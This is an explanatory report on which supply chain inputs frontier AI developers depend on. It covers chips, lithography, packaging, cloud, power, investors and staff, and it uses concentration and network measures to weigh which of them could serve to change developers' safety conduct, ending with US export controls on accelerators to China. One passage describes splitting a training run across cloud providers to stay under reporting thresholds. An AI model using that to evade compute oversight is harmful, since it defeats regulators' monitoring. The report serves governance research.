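# Which supply chain dependencies shape how frontier AI developers behave, and where intervention would work

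## What do frontier AI developers depend on, and what counts as changing their behaviour?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The largest outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's start-up xAI and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. These developers run their models on chips that other companies manufacture, often in data centres that other companies own, and draw power from grids they have little influence over. They also compete for experienced researchers, investors' money and paying customers. Each of these needs is a dependency, meaning an input or relationship that a developer cannot do without and that someone else controls.

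A dependency can become an intervention point, a place where a government, supplier or other actor can act to change what developers do. Such points are appealing because chips and power lines are physical and relatively few companies provide them, while software is easy to copy and can cross borders unseen. An intervention could change a developer's capability, meaning what its models can do, or how carefully it tests and guards those models. Taking away chips limits capability, but it is much less obvious that it makes the developer test its models more thoroughly or guard them better.

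### From lithography machine to training run

AI models run on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used for AI above 80 per cent and attributes part of that lead to CUDA, Nvidia software that AI programmers have come to treat as standard. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), AMD sells a rival product, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators, including Google, design their own chips. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it relies on other companies to manufacture its designs.

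Those manufacturers need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but neither has managed to bring an extreme ultraviolet machine to market. ASML in turn depends on a subsidiary of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss for optical parts, and has bought 24.9 per cent of that subsidiary.

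Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs the next step, fabrication, which builds circuits on wafers through a long series of processes. TSMC's leadership claimed in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Samsung and Intel can also produce advanced chips but have much less of this business.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, beside it to shorten the distance data travels. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining the stacks to the processor is a separate step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also does, using a process called CoWoS. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes about nine-tenths of this packaging to TSMC. Packaging used to be the cheap last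 stage of chipmaking. For accelerators, it now affects speed, power use, heat and the number of working units produced, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A packaging fault can waste several expensive chips at once.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain run by so few actors that any one of them can stop or slow everyone who needs it. ASML and TSMC run the clearest examples.

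Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the accelerators into servers, and a data-centre operator installs the servers, cools them and wires them together. The operator is very often a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The largest cloud providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

By contrast, utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities each control part of the electricity supply in their own region, and the shortage is often of grid connections rather than energy. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to join the grid, compared with less than two in 2008. *MIT Technology Review* estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what San Francisco uses in three days.

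During the training run, the developer divides one calculation among thousands of accelerators, which continuously exchange intermediate results. The run produces the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. The developer also needs accelerators after training, to run the model every time a customer uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and about half to serving users. If a supplier withdrew that computing power, OpenAI would lose income as well as research capacity.

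### Who owns and who rents

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, published estimates of computing power, or compute, for five developers in September 2026. It expresses compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. The table combines those estimates with the ownership arrangements that Epoch AI describes in its guides to the data.

| Developer | Whose computing power it uses | H100-equivalents, December 2025: median (90% interval) |
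|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | Uses part of Google's own fleet | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Amazon and Google; added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Uses part of Meta's own fleet; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
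| SpaceXAI | Uses SpaceX's fleet, part of which SpaceX rents to others | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that rent their computing capacity, are among the most closely watched, and both have shown interest in owning more of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions that Anthropic plans to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. But as of September, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes virtually all of the two developers' capacity as owned by their cloud partners.

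Google is at the other end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that it owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Most of that is in chips Google designed itself. DeepMind shares these chips with Google's advertising systems and cloud customers, which is why the interval in the table is so wide. Before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its computing power, though outside investors had a share in some of its data centres.

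A developer that owns its computing fleet doesn't need a cloud provider, but it still has almost all the other supply chain dependencies. Google's chips need fabrication, memory and packaging just as Nvidia's do. Renting can make a developer dependent on a competitor's parent company, as Anthropic is when it uses machines that belong to Google and SpaceX.

Suppliers also depend on developers. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, the accelerator that Amazon designs. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI takes to be OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting Nvidia chips through cloud providers. A supplier in this position can hurt the developer badly, but both sides know that the supplier would lose business by doing so.

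These estimates do not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which rely on a partly separate supply chain. Huawei supplies a growing share of their accelerators, and American export controls restrict the rest.

### People, money and customers

The remaining dependencies are harder to map. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map them by collecting more than 13,000 public documents and using a language model to extract every tie between organisations that the documents mention. They checked 50 ties by hand and fully confirmed 45. Because the method relies on what companies announce and journalists report, it shows who deals with whom better than it shows how much each side needs the other.

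The same companies are both suppliers to frontier AI developers and investors in them. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon added $4 billion to its stake in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division its primary training partner. Money that Microsoft and Amazon invest therefore comes back to them as payment for cloud services. The amounts are sometimes uncertain, even for well-known deals. In February 2026, one outlet reported a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment", while another put the likely investment at about $20 billion.

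Developers need this money because their costs are rising faster than most companies could afford. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Customers provide the rest, some of them through the same cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 by selling access to its models, and that Anthropic paid them about $360 million as their share. Amazon also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Government agencies and armed forces are also customers, and in negotiations they can use legal powers that ordinary customers lack.

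People are the dependency least like a supply chain, because a developer can sign a ten-year contract for electricity, but a researcher can resign and take undocumented knowledge along. Developers also depend on a much larger and less visible workforce, usually hired through contractors, that labels and writes training data. Scale AI, one of these contractors, was preparing data for Google, OpenAI and Microsoft when Meta bought 49 per cent of it for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Its other clients were then relying on a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

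### What counts as a change in conduct

Safety-relevant conduct is what a developer does about risk. To tell whether an intervention has altered it, one needs acts that somebody could in principle check:

- how long and how thoroughly the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, and whether it lets outsiders do the same;
- which safeguards it builds in, such as filters that refuse help with weapons;
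- how it protects the model's weights from theft, and its systems from misuse by staff or by the models themselves;
- which customers and uses it forbids, and whether it enforces the ban;
- what it discloses about test results, incidents and known weaknesses;
- how long it holds back a finished model when the results are worrying;
- what share of its staff and compute it gives to safety work.

Outsiders can see some of the acts on this list, such as publishing test reports, far more easily than others, such as maintaining security inside the company. An act on the list can also be meaningless, such as running a test that no model would fail. Still, the list distinguishes care from capability, as a hypothetical case shows.

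Cutting a developer's supply of compute can sharply reduce its capability without changing any of the behaviours on the list. Suppose a developer called Tarn rents 200,000 accelerators for a 90-day training run, and a government orders the cloud provider to halve the supply. Tarn trains on 100,000 accelerators for the same 90 days and ends up with a noticeably weaker model. It still carries out the three weeks of testing it had planned with one outside evaluator, and it releases the model a week after the tests end. It installs the same filters, lets the same 60 employees access the weights, sells to the same customers on the same terms and publishes the same kind of report. Five per cent of its staff and compute still go to safety.

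If Tarn had kept the larger model and trained it for 180 days, its release would have come three months later without anyone having been more careful. A delay therefore counts as conduct only when a developer holds back something it could release. A shortage can weaken safety research even where the company's priorities stay the same, because five per cent of half the compute gives the safety team half as many machines. Tarn might also fear that a rival was now ahead and cut its three weeks of testing to one.

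The order could still be worthwhile, because a weaker model can probably do less damage, and that may be what the government wanted. But it would be wrong to claim that the order made Tarn more careful.

### Four ways to use control of an input

Analyses of this kind of power usually start from a theory of relations between states. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because businesses find hubs efficient, and that governments can later use those hubs for their own purposes. One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative that by 2016 carried payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state can also monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's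 design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else).

A state may have one of these powers without the other. Each requires legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States and its European allies could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from its own companies, but it had no institutions for shutting other states out. The same requirements apply to accelerators. Their supply chain runs through Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American jurisdiction, so a government that wants to control all of it needs the others' help.

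The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover AI developers, because Farrell and Newman write about states that coerce other states or private parties. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as "an actor" exploiting its position in a network, which could include a company. An input can also be used in ways that neither cutting off nor watching quite describes, and four of these are worth distinguishing.

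Denial, the chokepoint effect, occurs when a supplier or government refuses to let a developer have an input. Whoever refuses doesn't need to know what the developer does with the input, and the refusal directly affects the developer's capabilities. Tarn's case was an example of denial.

Conditional supply means providing the input only to developers that meet stated requirements. A cloud provider could rent large clusters only to developers that allow outside testing. Suppliers already have the commercial tools for this. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that they can allocate scarce capacity, set licensing terms or decline particular customers. Unlike denial, conditions can specify an item on the list above. They are also more demanding, since the supplier must be willing to refuse customers who break them and able to detect violations, such as skipped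 tests, rather than rely on a signed promise.

The panopticon effect is the ability to observe developers through the suppliers they depend on. A cloud provider knows how many accelerators a customer rents and for how long, and a utility knows how much power a site draws. They can use this information to detect a very large training run, but they learn little about how the developer tested the resulting model unless a contract or law requires the developer to report more. Observation by itself changes a developer's conduct only if the developer expects someone to act on what they see.

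Commercial pressure works through price, investment, contracts and the prospect of future business, without anyone having to issue an order. If a bank refused to buy a model without evidence of sound security, the developer would have a reason to improve it. But commercial pressure can also push a developer to release a model early. An investor waiting for revenue gains from an early release, as does a cloud provider that earns a share of every sale, and a developer with $50 billion of computing bills to pay has reason to do what they want.

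## How is the importance of a dependency measured?

All four uses of an input are less effective if the developer can do without it or buy it elsewhere. Economists judge a buyer's alternatives from market shares, and network researchers count the ties between organisations. AI policy researchers have asked which inputs a government could control, and organisation theorists have studied when control of an input lets an outsider influence how a company behaves. These methods rank the dependencies differently.

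### Market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how far a few sellers dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with ten equal-sized sellers scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

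High-bandwidth memory makes a convenient example because only three companies sell it. Akimitsu puts the largest share at about 57 per cent and the index at 4,174, which implies shares of about 22 and 21 per cent for the other two:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

A market with 2.4 equal sellers would have the same score. American competition agencies classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

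Akimitsu applied the index to several layers of the AI supply chain, using figures as of July 2026. The last column below is calculated from the index by division.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (largest three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (largest three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
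| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steeply from the finished model back to the machines that make chips. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities have paid most attention to models, the least concentrated layer, and that the most concentrated layers are largely under foreign control, which leaves a domestic authority little power over them.

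This is a working paper by a single author, and its figures vary in quality. Akimitsu takes several chip figures from market trackers and uses cloud revenue to estimate installed computing capacity. The model figure comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out use of developers' own apps. The chipmaking figures are more robust, because they would still show high concentration if they were off by a few points. If TSMC had 80 per cent of advanced packaging instead of 90, the index would still be at least 6,400. The paper gives no index for accelerators, but the leading company's 86 per cent share alone would put it at about 7,400 or more.

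### Higher prices and lost supply

A seller who dominates a market can raise the price or stop selling. Akimitsu argues that for the inputs furthest up the supply chain, only a halt in sales is much of a threat. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's unit cost by about θ per cent.

Suppose that gallium, a metal used in some chips, accounts for 0.1 per cent of the cost of an accelerator. If its price tripled and the manufacturer used as much as before, the accelerator would cost 0.2 per cent more, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the manufacturer could get no gallium, it could not make the accelerator at all. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

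Akimitsu extends the argument to the whole supply chain, which seems too strong. Epoch AI estimates, in work that Akimitsu cites, that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If server prices rose by 10 per cent, the data centre would cost about 6 per cent more. For a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, the price of accelerators is a serious constraint even when supplies are plentiful. Electricity falls in between, because it is the largest operating cost of running a model but a small share of the total cost once hardware is included.

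### What market shares leave out

Two layers with almost the same index can differ greatly in how long it would take to replace the dominant supplier. Gallium production scores 9,804, close to lithography's 10,000. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and many refineries outside China do not extract it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the current output if operators installed extraction equipment. Lithography has no such unused capacity, since even ASML's established rivals have no extreme ultraviolet machine to sell.

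Even if the equipment is cheap, a new supplier may not appear. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material became available, and a company thinking of restarting production has to expect Chinese producers to undercut it too.

The index also describes a whole market rather than any one buyer. Tarn, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example, might rent 70 per cent of its computing power from one cloud provider and 30 per cent from another. An index of its own purchases would then be 70² + 30², or 5,800, about four times the figure for the cloud market as a whole. Tarn could in principle choose among many providers, but it can't move a training run to a new one quickly.

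Grouping sellers by country raises the index for high-bandwidth memory from 4,174 to roughly 6,600, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean and together sell nearly four-fifths of it. A developer negotiating a price would care about the lower figure, while a government planning an export control would care about the higher one, because the South Korean government has authority over both companies.

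Akimitsu gives electricity no index because the obstacle is the wait for a grid connection, which can delay a data centre even in a region with many competing power producers.

### A map of reported ties

Cen and colleagues look at relationships instead of market shares. They started with 36 organisations that provide AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Alibaba. For each organisation and each month since November 2022, they ran Google searches that paired its name with words such as "partnership" or "investment". A language model read every page twice, extracted the relationships and labelled each one with its type and direction.

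Merging variant names and dropping organisations that seldom appeared left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. For each pair of organisations, a tie of a given type and direction counts at most once a month. If 35 articles describe the same partnership in April, they add one tie, and another article in May adds a second.

Which organisation is best connected depends on the measure. Google has the most ties, 1,345, and lies most often on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more weight to ties with organisations that are themselves well connected. Nvidia can reach the most organisations, 1,817, in two steps down the chain.

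These rankings mostly describe large companies with many partners, so Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are. It treats each tie as a spring that pulls the supplier towards a position one step above its customer, then finds the positions that minimise the total strain on the springs. The method can handle loops, such as two companies that supply each other. In the ranking based on ties where one organisation provides something to another, TSMC scores highest, at 1.60, followed by the AI chip maker Groq, at 1.41. Next are Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing power, and then Broadcom. American federal agencies and the armed forces are near the bottom because they are buyers.

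The study is biased because it counts reported relationships and takes no account of money or volume. It records a tie between Microsoft and OpenAI in each of 48 months, partly because journalists write about them so often, while a contract that keeps a factory running for five years may appear in a single press release. In the computing hardware part of the network, Cen and colleagues count how many organisations each company deals with outside its own cluster of close partners. Nvidia has 165 and TSMC has 27, even though Nvidia would have few chips to sell to those 165 without TSMC.

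The other bias comes from the starting list, because the searches looked for the names on it. As expected, all fifteen organisations with the most ties were on the list. None of the six with the highest SpringRank scores were, so the search less easily explains that result. Even so, SpringRank measures position, not importance. GMI Cloud and TSMC have fairly close scores, but a developer could replace GMI Cloud far more easily. ASML appears in neither group. It sells its extreme ultraviolet machines to very few customers, which makes it a chokepoint but also makes it look minor in a count of ties.

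### Is the model layer concentrated?

The two studies seem to contradict each other about models. Akimitsu finds them the least concentrated layer of the supply chain, while Cen and colleagues place them among the most concentrated parts of the network. Yet Cen and colleagues report a lower index than Akimitsu does. Theirs is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the scale used above, and Akimitsu's is about 1,150.

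This is because they measure different things and compare the results with different standards. Akimitsu measures how requests are divided among roughly a dozen companies that supply models, and compares the result with the 1,800 threshold that competition agencies use. Cen and colleagues measure how reported ties are divided among 1,204 companies, many of which are customers. If all 1,204 had equal shares, the index would be about 8, so 360 is more than forty times that level. It falls between the figures for training data (260) and computing hardware (540).

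Akimitsu also gives two index values for the same layer. Counting the frontier models each organisation released in 2025 gives about 490. Counting frontier models by the developer's country gives 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, since nearly all come from the United States or China.

Which of these measures to use depends on the decision. Shares of use are the best guide to whether a customer unhappy with one developer's safety record could switch to another, although OpenRouter's users probably switch more readily than most. The figure by country is the useful one for a government that wants to know how many other governments it would have to persuade before a rule covered most frontier developers, and it suggests that one would be enough.

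### Four properties of computing power

An input can be vital to a developer and still be useless to a regulator who cannot find or withhold it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because it has four properties:

- It is detectable. The authors' figures imply that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before one counts networking, storage and cooling.
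- It is excludable. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, and nobody else can use the same computing power at the same time.
- It is quantifiable, since one can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- Its supply is concentrated.

They rate the other inputs on the same properties. "Compute" here includes the chips and the data centres that house them.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
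|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and five of the 19 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation. The reasoning behind the ratings is mostly easy to follow. The owner of a dataset can keep it private, but once someone has published it, taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Algorithms spread in the same way, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The network study offers a partial check on the ratings for concentration, since it also finds that ties over data are spread more evenly than ties over computing hardware.

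People are the hardest dependency to measure. A government can refuse a researcher a visa, and an employer can see who has left, but no one has a good way to tell how much a particular researcher contributes. Citation counts favour older scientists and differ between fields. Yet individual contributions can matter a great deal. Sastry and colleagues mention that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. An index of what a government can control would therefore miss one of the field's most consequential inputs.

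Some of compute's advantages may also fade. Governments often write rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) explains how such thresholds lose their meaning. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it responds, which a training threshold does not cover. Chips remain easy to count, but the count becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

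Detection could become harder too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer might split a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers in separate places that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves less of a pattern for an observer to notice. This shows that the method works, but only for a model far smaller than a frontier one. If it does scale up, large training runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade, according to the paper.

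A more basic limit for safety-relevant conduct is that compute is a poor indicator of how carefully a developer tests its models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre is not even enough to identify the models inside it. They also acknowledge that operators would have to monitor and report what customers do, which is the purpose of know-your-customer rules.

### When dependence becomes influence

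Organisation theorists have studied how needing something leads to obeying whoever controls it. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A depends more on B the more it wants something B controls, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. Since B usually needs something from A too, who can make demands depends on which of them is more dependent on the other.

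Suppose Tarn provides 40 per cent of its main cloud provider's revenue. If other developers are queuing for accelerators, Tarn would need 18 months to find equivalent capacity, while the provider could rent out Tarn's machines again within two months. The provider then has more bargaining power, despite the revenue at stake. In a glut, Tarn has more bargaining power, because it could move in a few weeks while the machines might stand idle for a year. The provider's market share could be the same in both cases.

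Emerson also described how the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. It can learn to want less, find other sources, join forces with others in the same position, or give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship. Anthropic, for example, has found other sources by renting from several cloud providers, and a developer that tried to train models with fewer chips would be learning to want less. Any attempt to use a dependency gives the developer a reason to take such steps, so the dependency's force is likely to decline with use.

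In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed these ideas into what is now called resource dependence theory. They asked when an organisation gives in to outside demands, and much of their answer concerns four factors.

They first consider how critical the resource is, which they distinguish from how much the organisation spends on it. Electricity is a small part of most offices' costs, but few could function without it. The argument about gallium depends on the same distinction.

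The next factor is discretion, the ability to decide who gets the resource and how they use it. Discretion can come from owning the resource, controlling access to it, using it, or making the rules about it. With a rented accelerator, four different parties may hold these powers. An investor owns the chip, a cloud provider controls access, a developer decides what to run, and a government makes rules for all of them. Knowing that "the cloud" is important to a developer therefore doesn't establish who has leverage over that developer.

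The number of alternatives matters for the reason Emerson gave. Finally, an organisation is more likely to comply with a demand when whoever makes it can see and assess what the organisation does. Many of the dependencies in AI look weakest on this condition. For example, a memory manufacturer could hardly tell whether a developer had run its tests.

Pfeffer and Salancik also noticed that an organisation faces demands from several groups, and complies less readily when those demands conflict. A cloud provider might ask a developer to test for another month while the developer's investors press for a release this week. If the investors control something the developer needs sooner, it will probably release this week.

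The theory is about whether a demand of any kind is likely to succeed. A supplier that a developer depends on heavily could use that power to get a higher price or an earlier release as easily as better security. The effect on safety therefore also depends on what the supplier wants.

### Five tests

Together these methods suggest five tests for whether a dependency could serve as an intervention point. They apply to electricity, staff, investors and customers as much as to chips.

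- **Criticality.** What would the developer have to stop doing without the input, and how soon? A power cut stops a data centre at once, whereas a halt in chip deliveries leaves the existing accelerators running.
- **Time to substitute.** How long would it take to find another supplier, switch technology or learn to manage with less? If Tarn would feel a shortage after six months and needs 24 months to replace the supplier, the supplier has about 18 months in which its refusal really hurts.
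- **Discretion.** Who can in fact withhold the input or attach conditions to it, and who can overrule them? A contract, a court or a government may prevent a supplier from acting even when it has no competitors.
- **Observability.** Can the holder of the input see the conduct it wants to change, or pay someone it trusts to check?
- **Motive.** Does the holder want safer conduct enough to lose business over it?

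A government that just wants to deny a developer an input needs only criticality, substitution and discretion, as long as it has the motive to act itself. Someone who wants more thorough testing in return for continued supply needs all five, and missing one can defeat the attempt. It would therefore be a mistake to measure influence by adding up scores.

Lithography illustrates the difference. No supplier has a higher market share than ASML, and replacing it could take decades, because extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry and colleagues note. But if ASML refused to sell new machines, developers would not be affected for a long time, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. ASML does not have sole discretion over its sales, since the Dutch government can restrict its exports. It also cannot see how developers test their models.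 Its motive is mixed, because it has a financial interest in the success of at least one developer. Cen and colleagues record that it invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025.

A large cloud provider looks much weaker on the index, because its whole market scores only 1,410. But its customers would need time to move, and it can cut off one customer without affecting the rest of the industry. It can also see how much computing power each customer uses, and its contracts could give it the right to inspect test results. It is less clear whether it would want to delay a release when it earns a share of the sales.

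## What do chip shortages and export controls change?

A developer may go without chips because suppliers cannot make enough or because a government forbids the sale. The United States has restricted China's access to accelerators since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how such restrictions affect companies that train AI models.

### What limits the supply of accelerators

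A manufacturer needs processor chips, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a place on an advanced packaging line to finish an accelerator, and the scarcest of these sets the output. Suppose each accelerator takes two processor chips and eight memory stacks, as Nvidia's B200 does. In one quarter the industry has 2.4 million processor chips, 8 million stacks and enough packaging for 1.1 million accelerators. Output in millions is then

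min(2.4 ÷ 2, 8 ÷ 8, 1.1) = min(1.2, 1.0, 1.1) = 1.0

Ten per cent more packaging would add nothing, while ten per cent more memory would add 100,000 accelerators.

Memory was already in short supply at the start of 2026. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026, and SK Hynix had found buyers for all its 2026 memory output by October 2025. TSMC can add packaging lines fairly quickly, and set out to double its packaging capacity in 2025. Leading-edge fabrication capacity takes longer to add. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the $52–56 billion the company planned to invest that year would add almost nothing to its 2026 output.

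The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but there is a shortage because demand has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it designs with Google, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s.

### Who gets the scarce chips

During shortages, suppliers tend to prioritize buyers who commit early and to large volumes. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for as many as 900,000 memory wafers a month. Developers that can't afford such a commitment have to rent whatever capacity cloud providers can spare.

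The effect of chip shortages on developers' conduct is poorly documented, and the clearest examples concern timing. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs" and made subscribers to its cheaper plan wait about a week. OpenAI needed the week to install chips, so the delay, like Tarn's longer training run, involved no extra care.

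Chip shortages can also limit safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". But OpenAI's total computing power was growing throughout that time, so its priorities must explain at least part of the team's difficulty.

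American politicians have tried to influence the allocation as well. Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act would have required sellers to offer AI chips to American companies before exporting them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying that kept the act out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. About a month later, the Commerce Department adopted part of the idea by making exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. *Export Controls*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the two conflict little because the H200, the chip in question, has a different supply chain from Nvidia's newest products. This is truer of fabrication than of packaging, since both the H200 and the newest products need TSMC's packaging.

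### American controls since 2022

In its original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China, and presumed that it would deny most applications. It cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance that violates human rights. The bureau wanted to limit what China could do with AI, so any effect on how carefully Chinese developers test or release models would have been a by-product.

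The first rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the altered chips in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records several further rounds. The table summarises these and the decision to allow H200 sales to China.

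| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls Nvidia's A100 and H100, and some chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to cover the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Beijing presses Washington to relax the memory controls |
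| January–May 2025 | Issues, then rescinds, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Chinese companies can go on renting computing power abroad |
| Spring–August 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, then approves sales for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Chinese regulators raise security concerns about the H20 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the H200 | Nvidia delivers very few before the autumn |

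President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best chip, in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then fixed the limits. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To get the first figure, one multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H200, using 8-bit numbers, that gives

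1,979 × 8 = 15,832

AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just inside the limit, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds it at about 36,000. The new policy allowed chips with nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, which scores about 2,370.

The licences capped shipments of a product to China at half the number shipped to American customers. They also required an independent American laboratory to confirm each shipment's specifications and the buyer to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The government could have made supply conditional on safety testing of the models that buyers would train on the chips, but it did not.

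The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000 of them, about 26 per cent. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

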